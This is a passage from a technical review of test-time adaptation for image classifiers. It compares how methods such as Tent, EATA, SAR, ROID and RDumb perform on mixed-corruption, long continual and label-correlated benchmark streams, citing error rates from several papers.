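Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023) compared the same methods on pure and mixed streams in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*. In the pure stream, the model adapts continually to one corruption after another at severity 5. In the mixed stream, images from all 15 corruptions arrive in random order. Their own method, ROID, gives more weight to test images with confident predictions that differ from the recent average. It also moves the model slightly back toward the source model after each update.

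The table gives their error rates, averaged over five runs. SAR is a method described below. The vision transformer (ViT) has no batch normalization.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, pure | CIFAR-10-C, mixed | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50, pure | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50, mixed | ImageNet-C, ViT, pure | ImageNet-C, ViT, mixed |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Source model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 20.4 | 33.8 | 68.6 | 82.5 | – | – |
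| Tent | 20.0 | 44.1 | 62.6 | 86.4 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| EATA | 17.9 | 28.6 | 58.0 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 51.8 |
| SAR | 20.4 | 33.8 | 61.9 | 79.4 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| ROID | 16.2 | 28.0 | 54.5 | 69.5 | 45.0 | 50.7 |

On ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, batch-norm adaptation improves on the source model by 13.4 points when each stream contains one corruption, but falls 0.5 points below it when corruptions are mixed. Tent goes from a gain of 19.4 points to a loss of 4.4. ROID still gains 12.5 points on the mixed stream, 45% of its gain on single-corruption streams. EATA keeps 40% of its gain and SAR keeps 13%.

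The results for single corruptions fit the example with clean images. On brightness, the mildest corruption, batch-norm adaptation reduces the ResNet-50's error from 41.3% to 35.0% in pure batches but raises it to 48.0% in mixed ones. In the mixed stream, it raises the error on 9 of the 15 corruption types and lowers it slightly on the three noise types, snow, contrast and pixelation.

Mixing corruptions does less harm on CIFAR-10-C, where batch-norm adaptation keeps 42% of its gain, perhaps because more of the shift is common to all the corruptions. Mixing still changes the ranking of methods. AdaContrast, which learns by comparing images with one another, ranks fifth of ten methods on the pure stream and first on the mixed one, with an error of 26.2%. On mixed ImageNet-C, its error is 90.8%, worse than the source model's.

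With the ViT, Tent and SAR lose only about half a point when corruptions are mixed, since layer normalization also computes its statistics within each image. ROID loses 5.7 points but remains the best method. Pooled statistics therefore probably account for much of the drop with the ResNet-50, although the two networks differ in other ways too.

Learning adds a second problem. Marsden and colleagues measured how far the frequencies of Tent's predicted classes drifted from the true ones, and found the drift grew fastest in mixed streams. They also removed ROID's components one by one and averaged the results over several datasets and networks. A basic version of the method had an error of 66.7% on mixed streams, against 57.7% for the source model. Weighting the images by confidence and diversity reduced the error to 46.4%. Averaging with the source model then raised it to 46.9%, although the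 same step had helped on pure streams. They suggest this averaging helps when a model adapts to a narrow set of images, which a mixed stream does not provide.

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), from the group that developed EATA, includes mixed corruptions as one of three "wild" tests, along with very small batches and class-ordered streams. The mixed stream combines all 50,000 images of each corruption, or 750,000 in total. The paper proposes SAR, a method designed for networks with group or layer normalization. SAR skips images with uncertain predictions. For the rest, it looks for parameters at which entropy stays low even if they change slightly, which makes a single misleading image less harmful.

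Avoiding batch normalization is not enough to protect Tent on the mixed stream when corruption is severe. At severity 5, Tent lowers the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group normalization from 30.6% without adaptation to 13.4%, while EATA raises it to 38.1% and SAR to 38.3%. For a ViT, Tent lowers accuracy from 29.9% to 16.5%, while EATA raises it to 55.7% and SAR to 57.1%. At severity 3, Tent raises the ViT's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2%, almost as high as SAR's 70.7%.

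*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the SAR paper, still describes batches with a single type of shift as a mild setting where adaptation often works best. Other researchers have adopted the mixed stream as a separate benchmark. *STAG* (2024), for example, presents an add-on to existing methods that raises SAR's accuracy on the mixed stream from 57.1% to 59.8% with a ViT.

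Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the compromise between corruptions in *MoETTA* by giving each adapted normalization layer nine alternative sets of scales and shifts, from which a small router picks one for each image. They first adapted a separate copy of a ViT to each ImageNet-C corruption with Tent and compared the directions in which the parameters had moved. The average cosine similarity was 0.69, and for one corruption the similarity to some others was close to zero. A single shared update is thus a compromise, though a usable one. If every pair had a similarity of 0.69, the average direction would still have a similarity of 0.84 to each of the 15 individual directions.

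On mixed ImageNet-C at severity 5, MoETTA reaches 67.2% accuracy with a ViT, compared with 55.5% for the source model, 60.8% for SAR, 63.2% for Tent and 66.2% for MGTTA, the next-best method. When all images in a batch must share one set of parameters, MoETTA's accuracy drops to 28.7%, so the design depends on choosing parameters for each image. Fan and colleagues tested MoETTA only on mixed streams, including broader "potpourri" mixtures, so it is unknown how much accuracy it loses from mixing. They cite a drop in MGTTA's accuracy from 71.3% on separate corruptions to 65.9% on mixed ones.

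The gains in these papers are not directly comparable because the ViTs start from very different accuracies. SAR gains 27.2 points on the mixed stream in its original paper, 7.9 in the tests by Marsden and colleagues, and 5.2 in those by Fan and colleagues, where the source model is much stronger. Tent's failure in the SAR paper may also be partly due to its learning rate, which Niu and colleagues set to 0.001 for the ViT. Fan and colleagues also found that Tent did worse than the source model at that rate, with 53.6% accuracy, but it reached 63.1% at half the rate.

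### Mixing and batch size

A mixed batch of 64 images contains only about four with each corruption, so its poor results could be due to too few images of each kind rather than to mixing. A larger batch would reduce only the first problem. If each image in the earlier example contributed one independent value, the error in the estimated mean of a pure batch would be about 0.5 with 4 images and 0.13 with 64. The offset of 0.89 in a half-and-half batch would remain however large the batch, because even a perfect estimate of the pooled mean and variance is the wrong correction for both groups.

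Niu and colleagues ran Tent on a batch-norm ResNet-50 with mixed batches of up to 1,024 images and with single images in pure streams. The table adds the number of updates, calculated from each stream's length.

| Stream at severity 5 | Batch size | Images per corruption in a batch | Updates | Accuracy |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| No adaptation | – | – | – | 18.0% |
| Pure | 64 | 64 | 782 for each corruption | 42.6% |
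| Pure | 1 | 1 | 50,000 for each corruption | 0.1% |
| Mixed | 64 | about 4 | 11,719 in total | 2.3% |
| Mixed | 1,024 | about 68 | 733 in total | 16.4% |

The most useful comparison is between pure batches of 64 and mixed batches of 1,024, which have nearly the same number of images per corruption and a similar number of updates per run. Their accuracies still differ by 26 points, so a shortage of images cannot explain the gap. The mixed stream also remains less accurate than the source model.

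Niu and colleagues attribute the rise from 2.3% to 16.4% to more accurate statistics in larger batches. But larger batches also mean fewer updates, so Tent has fewer chances to damage the model. Batch-norm adaptation, which makes no updates, reaches 17.5% accuracy on Marsden and colleagues' mixed stream. Much of the apparent benefit of a large batch may therefore come from Tent changing the model less.

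The loss from mixing corruptions is smaller at severity 3. Tent raises accuracy from 39.8% to 59.0% when each stream contains a single corruption, but only to 40.7% with mixed batches of 64. Its best result on mixed streams is 49.1%, with batches of 256.

Small batches are a serious problem even when the stream contains only one corruption at a time. On the batch-norm network, Tent's accuracy fell sharply with batches of fewer than 8 images. With one image it was no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, even though Niu and colleagues had reduced the learning rate. The ViT was far less sensitive, and with single images its accuracy rose from 29.9% to 47.7% with Tent and 56.3% with SAR. With networks like the ViT, researchers can also simulate a larger batch by adding up the gradients from several single images before each update. Marsden and colleagues found that this gave Tent the same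 error as ordinary batches of 64 and used about one fourteenth of the memory.

The usual batch size of 64 to 200 favors networks with batch normalization, but it is reasonable for a system that can wait for that many similar images. Single-image results are more relevant to users who need an immediate answer for each image.

### Resets when the corruption changes

Restoring the source model before each new corruption requires knowing when the corruption changes, and that information might not be available in deployment. A factory worker could trigger a reset after cleaning a lens, but there is no similar signal when fog sets in.

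Resets make no difference to batch-norm adaptation with $N=0$, because it keeps nothing from one batch to the next, but they do matter for Tent. With resets, Guha Majumdar and Saha found that Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 was 1.9 points lower than that of batch-norm adaptation. Without resets, Marsden and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.4 points on the same type of network. Batch-norm adaptation had almost the same error in both studies, so the missing resets are a likely reason for the smaller gap. Mixing the corruptions then raised Tent's error from 20.0% to 44.1%, which suggests that on this benchmark single-corruption batches help Tent much more than resets do.

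Resets matter more on CIFAR-100-C. Without them, Tent's error rose from 37.3% on Gaussian noise, the first corruption, to 93.7% on JPEG compression, the last, where the source model's error was only 41.2%. When Marsden and colleagues repeated a single corruption several times, Tent remained stable on most types, so switching between corruptions contributed to the collapse.

Methods that average their statistics over time can also perform poorly when they get no signal that the corruption has changed. One such method, RoTTA, had an error of 91.3% on defocus blur, which came directly after the three noise types in the ImageNet-C sequence. The source model's error was 81.7%, and batch-norm adaptation's was 84.9%. Marsden and colleagues attribute RoTTA's trouble at such transitions to the statistics it carries over from earlier images.

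Resetting the model between corruptions also limits how far a failure can spread. In the single-image tests by Niu and colleagues, Tent's accuracy with the ViT was only 1.0% on shot noise, but 43.3% on impulse noise, for which the model had been reset. A mixed stream has no boundary at which to reset the model, so a collapse affects every corruption that follows.

Some methods reset the model without being told that the corruption has changed. SAR resets when its average entropy falls below 0.2, because a collapsed model is extremely confident. MEMO resets after every image, so it raises the batch-norm ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 23.9% whether the corruptions are separate or mixed. Tent reaches 42.6% when they are separate, and it is also much faster. Niu and colleagues measured 55,980 seconds for MEMO and 110 for Tent on 50,000 images, using a ResNet-50 with group normalization.

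## Length of the stream and how corruptions change

A standard run on one corruption ends after about 50 updates on CIFAR-10-C and 782 on the full ImageNet-C. The protocol then restores the source model, which erases any damage from the updates. A system in continuous use could make hundreds of thousands of updates without a reset.

### How slow damage escapes a short test

Maharana and colleagues distinguish two kinds of slow damage. In error accumulation, a model learns from its own wrong predictions and so makes more of them. In catastrophic forgetting, repeated updates erode what the model learned in training.

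Test-time adaptation can improve accuracy at first and later reduce it. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) reproduced this in *RDumb* with artificial data in which one direction separates two classes and another carries mostly noise. They ran Tent on a model with one batch-normalization layer and one linear layer. With moderate noise, accuracy rose and stayed high. With stronger noise, accuracy rose until the model began using the noise to make confident predictions, then fell while entropy remained low. In a test that stopped near the peak, both cases would look like successes.

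Press and colleagues also found that the adapted parameters of a ResNet-50 grow over a long run. The growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so it cannot be used as an early warning.

### Joining the 15 corruptions into one stream

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) made the continual test popular in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*. They ran the 15 corruption types at severity 5 as one unbroken stream. Their CIFAR-10-C results include Tent with and without resets. The table gives some of the error rates and each corruption's position in the stream.

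| Corruption | Batch-norm adaptation | Tent with resets | Tent without resets |
|--|--|--|--|
| Gaussian noise (1st) | 28.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Impulse noise (3rd) | 36.3 | 33.0 | 28.6 |
| Defocus blur (4th) | 12.8 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| Contrast (12th) | 12.6 | 12.1 | 20.3 |
| JPEG (15th) | 27.3 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Mean of all 15 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 20.7 |

Without resets, Tent does better on impulse noise, presumably because it has already adapted to two other kinds of noise. It then does worse on most later corruptions, and its average advantage over batch-norm adaptation disappears.

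In a second test, the severity of each corruption rose from 1 to 5 and fell back to 1 before the next type began. Tent's error was 30.7%, against 24.8% for the source model and 13.7% for batch-norm adaptation. These images are less corrupted on average than those at severity 5, but each corruption has nine stages instead of one. If every stage uses the whole test set, the stream is nine times as long, which probably explains why Tent did so much worse.

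The same paper introduced CoTTA, which trains a student copy of the network to match the predictions of a teacher copy, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. CoTTA also resets a small random share of the student's weights to their source values at every step. Its error was 16.2% at severity 5 and 10.4% in the gradual test.

The severity-5 sequence is still in use, and *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) describes it with the same fixed order, from Gaussian noise to JPEG compression. On ImageNet-C, the sequence has two lengths. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) uses the common version, which has 75,000 images, while Press and colleagues used all 750,000. With batches of 64, the shorter version allows about 1,200 updates and the longer one about 11,700.

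The length of the sequence can change whether adaptation appears to help or hurt. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) measured 37.3% accuracy for Tent with a ResNet-50 on the sequence at its common length, compared with 18.0% for the source model. On the 750,000-image version, Press and colleagues measured 15.6% for Tent, below the same 18.0% source accuracy.

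Even the longer version keeps several conventions:

- **Abrupt changes.** One corruption stops and another starts at full strength, whereas dust builds up on a lens gradually.
- **Uneven difficulty.** A drop in accuracy may mean that the model has deteriorated or only that a harder corruption has begun. The order also matters. Across ten orders, Tent's accuracy had a reported spread of 3.5 points.
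- **Limited length.** Press and colleagues saw CoTTA's accuracy declining, but the stream ended before they could tell whether it would level off or fall below the source model's.
- **Repeated photographs.** As in the CIFAR-10-C version, each photograph appears 15 times.

### How Continually Changing Corruptions works

Press and colleagues built a longer benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which one corruption gradually replaces another while the difficulty for an unadapted ResNet-50 stays nearly constant.

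1. **Make the severities finer.** They interpolated the settings of the original corruptions to get severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, or 21 levels.
2. **Combine two corruptions.** Every image receives corruption $c_1$ at severity $s_1$ and then $c_2$ at severity $s_2$.
3. **Measure the difficulty of every combination.** They applied each one to 5,000 ImageNet validation images and recorded the accuracy $A(s_1,s_2)$ of a ResNet-50. With 210 ordered pairs of corruptions and 441 pairs of severities, this took about 463 million image evaluations.
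4. **Set a target accuracy $a$.** The targets are 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard.
5. **Find a path from one corruption to the other.** The path starts with $s_2=0$ and ends with $s_1=0$. Each move either lowers $s_1$ or raises $s_2$ by 0.25. Among the possible paths with $L$ points, the algorithm looks for the one with average accuracy closest to the target, which means minimizing

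$$\left|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}A\big(s_1^{(j)},s_2^{(j)}\big)-a\right| .$$

6. **Generate the images.** At each point on the path, the program draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 validation photographs, depending on the chosen speed. It crops and flips them at random before applying the two corruptions.
7. **Continue with a new corruption.** The second corruption becomes the first, and the program draws another to replace it. This repeats until the run contains 7.5 million images.

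CCC has 27 runs, one for each combination of three difficulties, three speeds and three random orders. On CCC-Medium, the path from one corruption to the next has 34 points on average, so the change takes about 68,000 images at the middle speed. A run at that speed contains roughly 110 such changes.

The main argument for shorter tests is that long ones are slow. At the speed that Niu and colleagues measured for Tent, one run takes nearly 5 hours and all 27 take more than 5 days. Sójka and colleagues estimated that MEMO would need 972 hours for one run. A short test with resets is also reasonable for a system that restarts often, but it can't show whether a method is safe to leave running.

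### Scores on the longer benchmark

Press and colleagues tested the same methods on the 750,000-image concatenated set and on CCC. Every method used a ResNet-50 and batches of 64. The table gives their accuracies.

| Method | Concatenated set | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
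| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA and CoTTA both outperform the source model on the concatenated set but collapse on CCC-Medium. ETA's accuracy falls from 43.8% to 1.1% and CoTTA's from 34.0% to 7.7%, although the source model's accuracy is about the same on both tests. On CCC-Medium, only EATA and RDumb outperform batch-norm adaptation, which cannot deteriorate over time.

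EATA's stability also depends on the network. With a vision transformer, its accuracy was higher than the source model's on the concatenated set (44.4% against 40.1%) but lower on CCC-Medium (38.5% against 42.0%).

Length alone may not explain ETA's result. An average accuracy of 1.1% over 7.5 million images amounts to 82,500 correct answers. A model as accurate as RDumb would reach that total within the first 212,000 images, so ETA must have failed early, even though it processed all 750,000 images of the concatenated set without failing. The concatenated set includes easy stretches, such as brightness, that may let a model recover, whereas CCC-Medium has none and usually applies two corruptions at once.

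*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* reports a rerun that suggests ETA fails at a different point. ETA's average accuracy on CCC-Medium was 19.0%, slightly above the source model's 16.9%, with a large reported spread of 6.9 points. By the same calculation, ETA would have worked well for about half of the run. On CCC-Hard it collapsed again, to 0.3%. The evidence against CoTTA is more consistent, as three groups measured its accuracy on CCC-Medium at 7.7%, 9.8% and 8.3%.

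### Why periodic resets work

RDumb adds only periodic resets to ETA. It restores the source model every 1,000 steps (64,000 images) whether or not the corruption has changed, so it needs no outside signal.

Resetting works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On the holdout corruptions, ETA reached its highest accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. With a reset every 1,000 steps, the model relearns for about a fifth of the time and stays near its peak for the rest, and any damage lasts at most 1,000 steps.

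Press and colleagues chose the reset interval on the holdout corruptions, where accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Resetting too often lowered accuracy more than resetting somewhat too late. The usual ImageNet-C evaluation restores the source model after 782 steps, which is close to the best interval. It therefore gives every method much of RDumb's protection, and it also resets exactly when the corruption changes.

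The 75,000-image sequence has only 5,000 images per corruption, so the corruption changes before ETA reaches its peak performance. Short streams can therefore both understate how much a method gains on a lasting corruption and hide its later decline.

RDumb's lead on the concatenated set depends on how strongly EATA holds its parameters near the source values. When Press and colleagues reduced the strength of this constraint from 2,000 to 100, the best value on the holdout corruptions, EATA reached 46.7% on the concatenated set, just above RDumb's 46.5%. The same change made EATA less stable on the longer CCC-Hard stream, where its accuracy fell from 8.7% to 3.8%.

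Resets can also lower accuracy. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* compares RDumb's accuracy in the 10 batches before and after each reset. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and the model then took an average of 214 batches to recover. The other resets raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average, so in those cases the adapted model was already doing worse than a freshly reset one.

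The paper's method, ASR, resets when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, starting with the layers nearest the output. Combined with ROID, it reached 42.8% on CCC-Medium and 22.2% on CCC-Hard. RDumb's fixed resets raised ROID's result on CCC-Hard from 12.5% to 15.4% but slightly lowered it on CCC-Medium, from 40.5% to 40.1%.

### A frozen teacher instead of resets

Sójka and colleagues also criticize the drops in accuracy after RDumb's resets, arguing that a reliable method should perform consistently throughout. They propose to stop updating the teacher in methods such as CoTTA. An ordinary teacher's weights after $n$ updates are

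$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n=\beta^n\theta_0+(1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\theta^{\text{student}}_i ,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the source weights and $\beta$ is usually 0.999. After 1,172 updates, the length of the 75,000-image sequence, the source weights still have a direct share of 31%. After ten times as many, their share is below 0.001%, and the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their errors. Setting $\beta=1$ keeps the teacher at its source weights forever. The student still learns, because the two networks process differently altered versions of each image, and it makes the final predictions.

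Sójka and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-C sequence 20 times and also used one run of CCC-Medium. The table gives accuracies for a batch size of 64. AdaContrast and RoTTA, like CoTTA, normally use a moving-average teacher.

| Method | Sequence once | Sequence 20 times | CCC-Medium |
|--|--|--|--|
| Source model | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 31.4 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| RDumb | 40.0 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
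| AdaContrast | 34.8 | 18.8 | 2.4 |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 35.1 | 40.4 | 23.6 |
| RoTTA | 32.4 | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| RoTTA, frozen teacher | 30.6 | 32.9 | 21.7 |
| CoTTA | 36.8 | 52.8 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 31.7 | 35.4 | 26.3 |

Freezing the teacher prevents all three collapses on CCC-Medium, but the three methods still score below batch-norm adaptation and more than 10 points below RDumb. A simpler version, which uses only AdaContrast's contrastive loss and a frozen teacher, does better at 31.8%. Sójka and colleagues describe their approach as comparable to RDumb, with no reset interval to tune. The comparison fits AdaContrast's results on the repeated sequence but not the results on CCC.

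### Whether repeated photographs help

CoTTA's accuracy rises from 36.8% to 52.8% when the sequence repeats, but it collapses on CCC. This may be because the repeated sequence reuses the same photographs. At the common length of 5,000 images per corruption, each photograph appears 300 times in 20 repetitions. The model adapts without labels, but it has many chances to make its predictions for each photograph more consistent.

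*Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports a smaller effect of this kind over three rounds of five CIFAR-10-C corruptions. CoTTA's average error fell from 13.7% in the first round to 13.2% in the second and 13.0% in the third, while batch-norm adaptation stayed at 15.5%. Each round repeats the same corruptions and photographs, so repeated exposure to either could explain CoTTA's improvement.

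AdaContrast and RoTTA both got much worse over the 20 repetitions, so repetition doesn't protect every method. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) also found that CoTTA, EATA and RoTTA deteriorated on recurring CIFAR-10-C streams, though its streams also had correlated labels.

CCC also repeats photographs, drawing all 7.5 million of its images from the same 50,000 validation photographs. Each photograph therefore appears about 150 times on average, although Press and colleagues describe the images as new. Random crops and flips make the copies less alike. A clean test would vary only how often each photograph appears, keeping the corruptions and the number of updates fixed. None of these experiments does that, so the size of the effect of repetition remains unknown.

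### Why a CIFAR-10-C study saw no collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha reset the model for every condition in their main experiment, but they also ran a continual test of 256 batches. It cycled through six corruptions at severity 5, switching every 32 batches, and none of the three methods, including Tent, collapsed. Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice, 160 batches apart. From the first appearance to the second, Tent's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% on the noise and stayed at about 86.6% on the blur.

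Batch-norm adaptation had exactly the same accuracy both times, 72.46% on the noise and 85.94% on the blur. Different images would almost certainly have given slightly different accuracies, so the second appearance probably reused the same batches. Tent's 2-point improvement may therefore come partly from adapting to the same images again.

The stream was also very short. The reported accuracies fit batches of 64, which would make it about 16,400 images long. Even batches of 200 would make it only 51,200. When Sójka and colleagues repeated the full CIFAR-10-C sequence 20 times, Tent made about 47,000 updates, more than 180 times as many as on this stream. Its accuracy was 77.8% over a single pass but 20.1% over the 20 repetitions, far below the source model's 56.5%. Guha Majumdar and Saha limit their conclusion to the stream length they tested and note that they did not try longer ones.

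However, Press and colleagues found that Tent did not collapse on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images, far more than the 3 million in the test by Sójka and colleagues. The size of the updates may explain the different results. Sójka and colleagues used the same learning rate as the original Tent experiments, 0.001, but with batches of 64, half the original size. Tent was already 1.4 points less accurate than batch-norm adaptation after one pass, so the decline had probably begun before the first repetition.

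## Balanced and shuffled labels

Almost all the streams described so far present the classes in equal numbers and random order. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of each class, CIFAR-100 has 100 and ImageNet has 50. After shuffling, a batch of 200 CIFAR-10 images contains about 20 of each class, give or take 4. A batch of 64 ImageNet images contains about 62 different classes, so most classes are missing but none dominates. The class mix of every batch therefore resembles that of the training set.

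Shuffling keeps the score from depending on an arbitrary order and separates the effect of the corruption from that of the images' content. It is also a fair model of a server that receives photographs from many unrelated users. By contrast, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) point out in *NOTE* that a camera on a car records mostly cars on a highway, but more pedestrians and bicycles downtown.

### How class content enters the batch statistics

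Suppose one channel of a network responds to dogs. Its values average 3 on images of dogs and 0 on all other images, with a variance of 1 within each group. If dogs make up 10% of a batch, the batch mean is 0.3 and the variance is $1+0.1\times0.9\times3^2=1.81$. Normalization moves a typical dog image to $(3-0.3)/\sqrt{1.81}\approx2.0$, well above the other images. In a batch that contains only dogs, the mean is 3 and the variance is 1, so a typical dog image ends up at 0 and the channel no longer indicates that it shows a dog.

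| Share of dogs in the batch | Typical dog after normalization | Typical other image |
|--|--|--|
| 10% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 90% | 0.2 | −2.0 |
| 100% | 0 | – |

The same arithmetic explains why batch-norm adaptation works so well on shuffled images. If class $k$ has a channel mean of $m_k$ and makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the batch, and a corruption adds $d$ to every image, then a typical image of class $j$ is normalized to

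$$\frac{(m_j+d)-\big(\sum_k \pi_k m_k+d\big)}{\sigma_B}=\frac{m_j-\sum_k \pi_k m_k}{\sigma_B},$$

where $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the batch. The corruption's shift $d$ cancels out, but the class shares $\pi_k$ remain. In a balanced, shuffled stream they are nearly the same in every batch, so they do no harm.

If fog adds 2 to this channel, an all-dog batch has a mean of 5. A corruption that adds 5 to a batch without dogs would produce the same mean, and the layer cannot distinguish the two cases. Normalizing with the stored training statistics would give a foggy dog a value of 3.5 and any other foggy image 1.3. Both values are too high, but the dog's is still well above the others, so the source model can do better here than the adapted one.

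### Objectives that depend on varied predictions

Some methods also use the balance of the classes in what they optimize. One is SHOT, which adapts a network's convolutional filters by maximizing the mutual information between images and predictions. For a batch of $n$ images with predictions $p_i$ and average prediction $\bar p$, this is

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i).$$

The first term rewards an even spread of predictions over the classes, and the second rewards confident predictions, as in Tent. With ten classes, $I$ reaches its maximum of 2.30 when the model confidently assigns a tenth of the batch to each class. On an all-dog batch, a model that confidently labels every image "dog" scores 0, the same as a model that gives every class a probability of 10%. The confident model can raise its score only by labelling some of the dogs as other classes.

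EATA and ROID encourage varied predictions more mildly, through the images they learn from, without pushing the predictions themselves toward a uniform mix.

Tent has no such term, yet its updates still depend on a variety of classes. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example that has two classes, red and green. Minimizing entropy moves the decision boundary away from the images in the current batch. If the first two batches contain only red images, the boundary moves toward the green ones and eventually past them. When green images arrive in the third batch, the model classifies them as red with high confidence.

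This failure is hard to notice without labels. When Boudiaf and colleagues ran entropy minimization on batches sorted by class, accuracy collapsed at two of three learning rates, but the entropy curves were not useful for detecting the collapse.

### How researchers make correlated streams

CIFAR and ImageNet have no natural order in time, so researchers impose one, usually with the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. They divide the test stream into $T$ time slots, draw $T$ shares for each class, and distribute the images of that class over the slots in those proportions.

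A concentration parameter, written $\alpha$ or $\delta$, controls how unequal the shares are. If every slot has the same parameter $\alpha$, two random images of one class fall into the same slot with a probability of about

$$\frac{\alpha+1}{T\alpha+1}.$$

With ten slots, this is 11% for $\alpha=10$, close to the 10% of a shuffled stream. It rises to 18% for $\alpha=1$, 55% for $\alpha=0.1$ and 92% for $\alpha=0.01$. The result also depends on the number of slots, so two papers that use the same $\alpha$ may have streams that are not equally correlated.

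Gong and colleagues considered ImageNet's 50 validation images per class too few for this procedure, so they sorted the ImageNet-C stream by class. A batch of 64 then contains two or three classes.

### What label order does to the scores

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces TTAB, a benchmark that separates label skew from corruption. On uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the only problem is a strongly skewed mix of classes in each batch ($\alpha=0.01$), the source model has an error of 7.8%. Batch-norm adaptation raises it to 77.8% and Tent to 76.3%.

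With weaker skew ($\alpha=1$), batch-norm adaptation still raises the error from 6.5% to 18.2%. Label skew may not cause all of this increase, since the method also raises the error from 12.8% to 19.0% on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs to which TTAB adds no skew. But at $\alpha=0.01$, a similar 6.2-point increase would explain only a small part of the 70-point loss.

SHOT helps separate the harm done by learning from the harm done by the batch statistics, because it does not use the test batch's means and variances. On the strongly skewed clean images, its error is 10.1% if the model is reset before every batch (TTAB calls this "episodic") and 39.1% if the model carries its state from batch to batch, so most of the damage builds up over many updates.

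The next table combines TTAB's error rates for shuffled and class-correlated streams at severity 5. All methods carry their state forward except MEMO, which TTAB resets before every batch. TTT is the rotation-prediction method of Sun and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, correlated |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Source model | 44.3 | 44.3 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
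| Batch-norm adaptation | 27.5 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 96.3 |
| Tent | 21.7 | 79.6 | 61.9 | 97.5 |
| SAR | 21.9 | 79.6 | 59.1 | 97.2 |
| SHOT | 21.0 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 93.5 |
| TTT | 20.0 | 29.7 | – | – |
| NOTE | 24.0 | 25.7 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| MEMO | 38.1 | 12.7 | 81.3 | 70.7 |

Batch-norm adaptation lowers error by 16.8 points on shuffled CIFAR-10-C but raises it by 35.6 points when the labels are correlated. The images, corruptions and network are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the order of the labels. The errors of Tent, SAR, SHOT, TTT and NOTE span 4 points on the shuffled stream but more than 50 points on the correlated one.

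TTT still improves on the source model by 14.6 points. Its learning task doesn't involve the classes, which probably makes a skewed batch less harmful.

These scores are optimistic for the methods that learn, because Zhao and colleagues searched for the best combination of learning rate and number of steps and used the true labels to decide which update to keep. Even with this help, Tent did no better than batch-norm adaptation on correlated CIFAR-10-C.

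Another of their experiments suggests that the match between training and test labels matters more than balance. They retrained only the last layer of a network on a skewed set of labels. On CIFAR-10-C images with the same skew, batch-norm adaptation reduced the error from 12.6% to 7.9%, and SHOT reduced it to 5.4%. On uniformly distributed test labels, which didn't match the skewed training labels, the error was 76.1% without adaptation and 80.7% with batch-norm adaptation. In the usual benchmarks, the training and test labels are both balanced, so this mismatch never occurs.

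### Why MEMO's error is so low

The original MEMO adapts to one image at a time and resets after each one, so the order of the images can't affect its score. In TTAB, reordering the images changes MEMO's error on CIFAR-10-C from 38.1% to 12.7%, so the cause must be something TTAB does with whole batches.

TTAB adds up MEMO's gradients over all images in a batch and then makes a shared update, so that every method uses the same batch size. It also tries up to 50 update steps per batch (25 on large datasets) and uses the true labels to select the best version of the model.

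The labels alone do not explain the result. With the same selection procedure, MEMO improves on the source model by 6.2 points on shuffled CIFAR-10-C and by 31.6 points on the correlated stream. Tent is also reset before every batch and helped by the labels, yet its error on the correlated stream is 79.2%.

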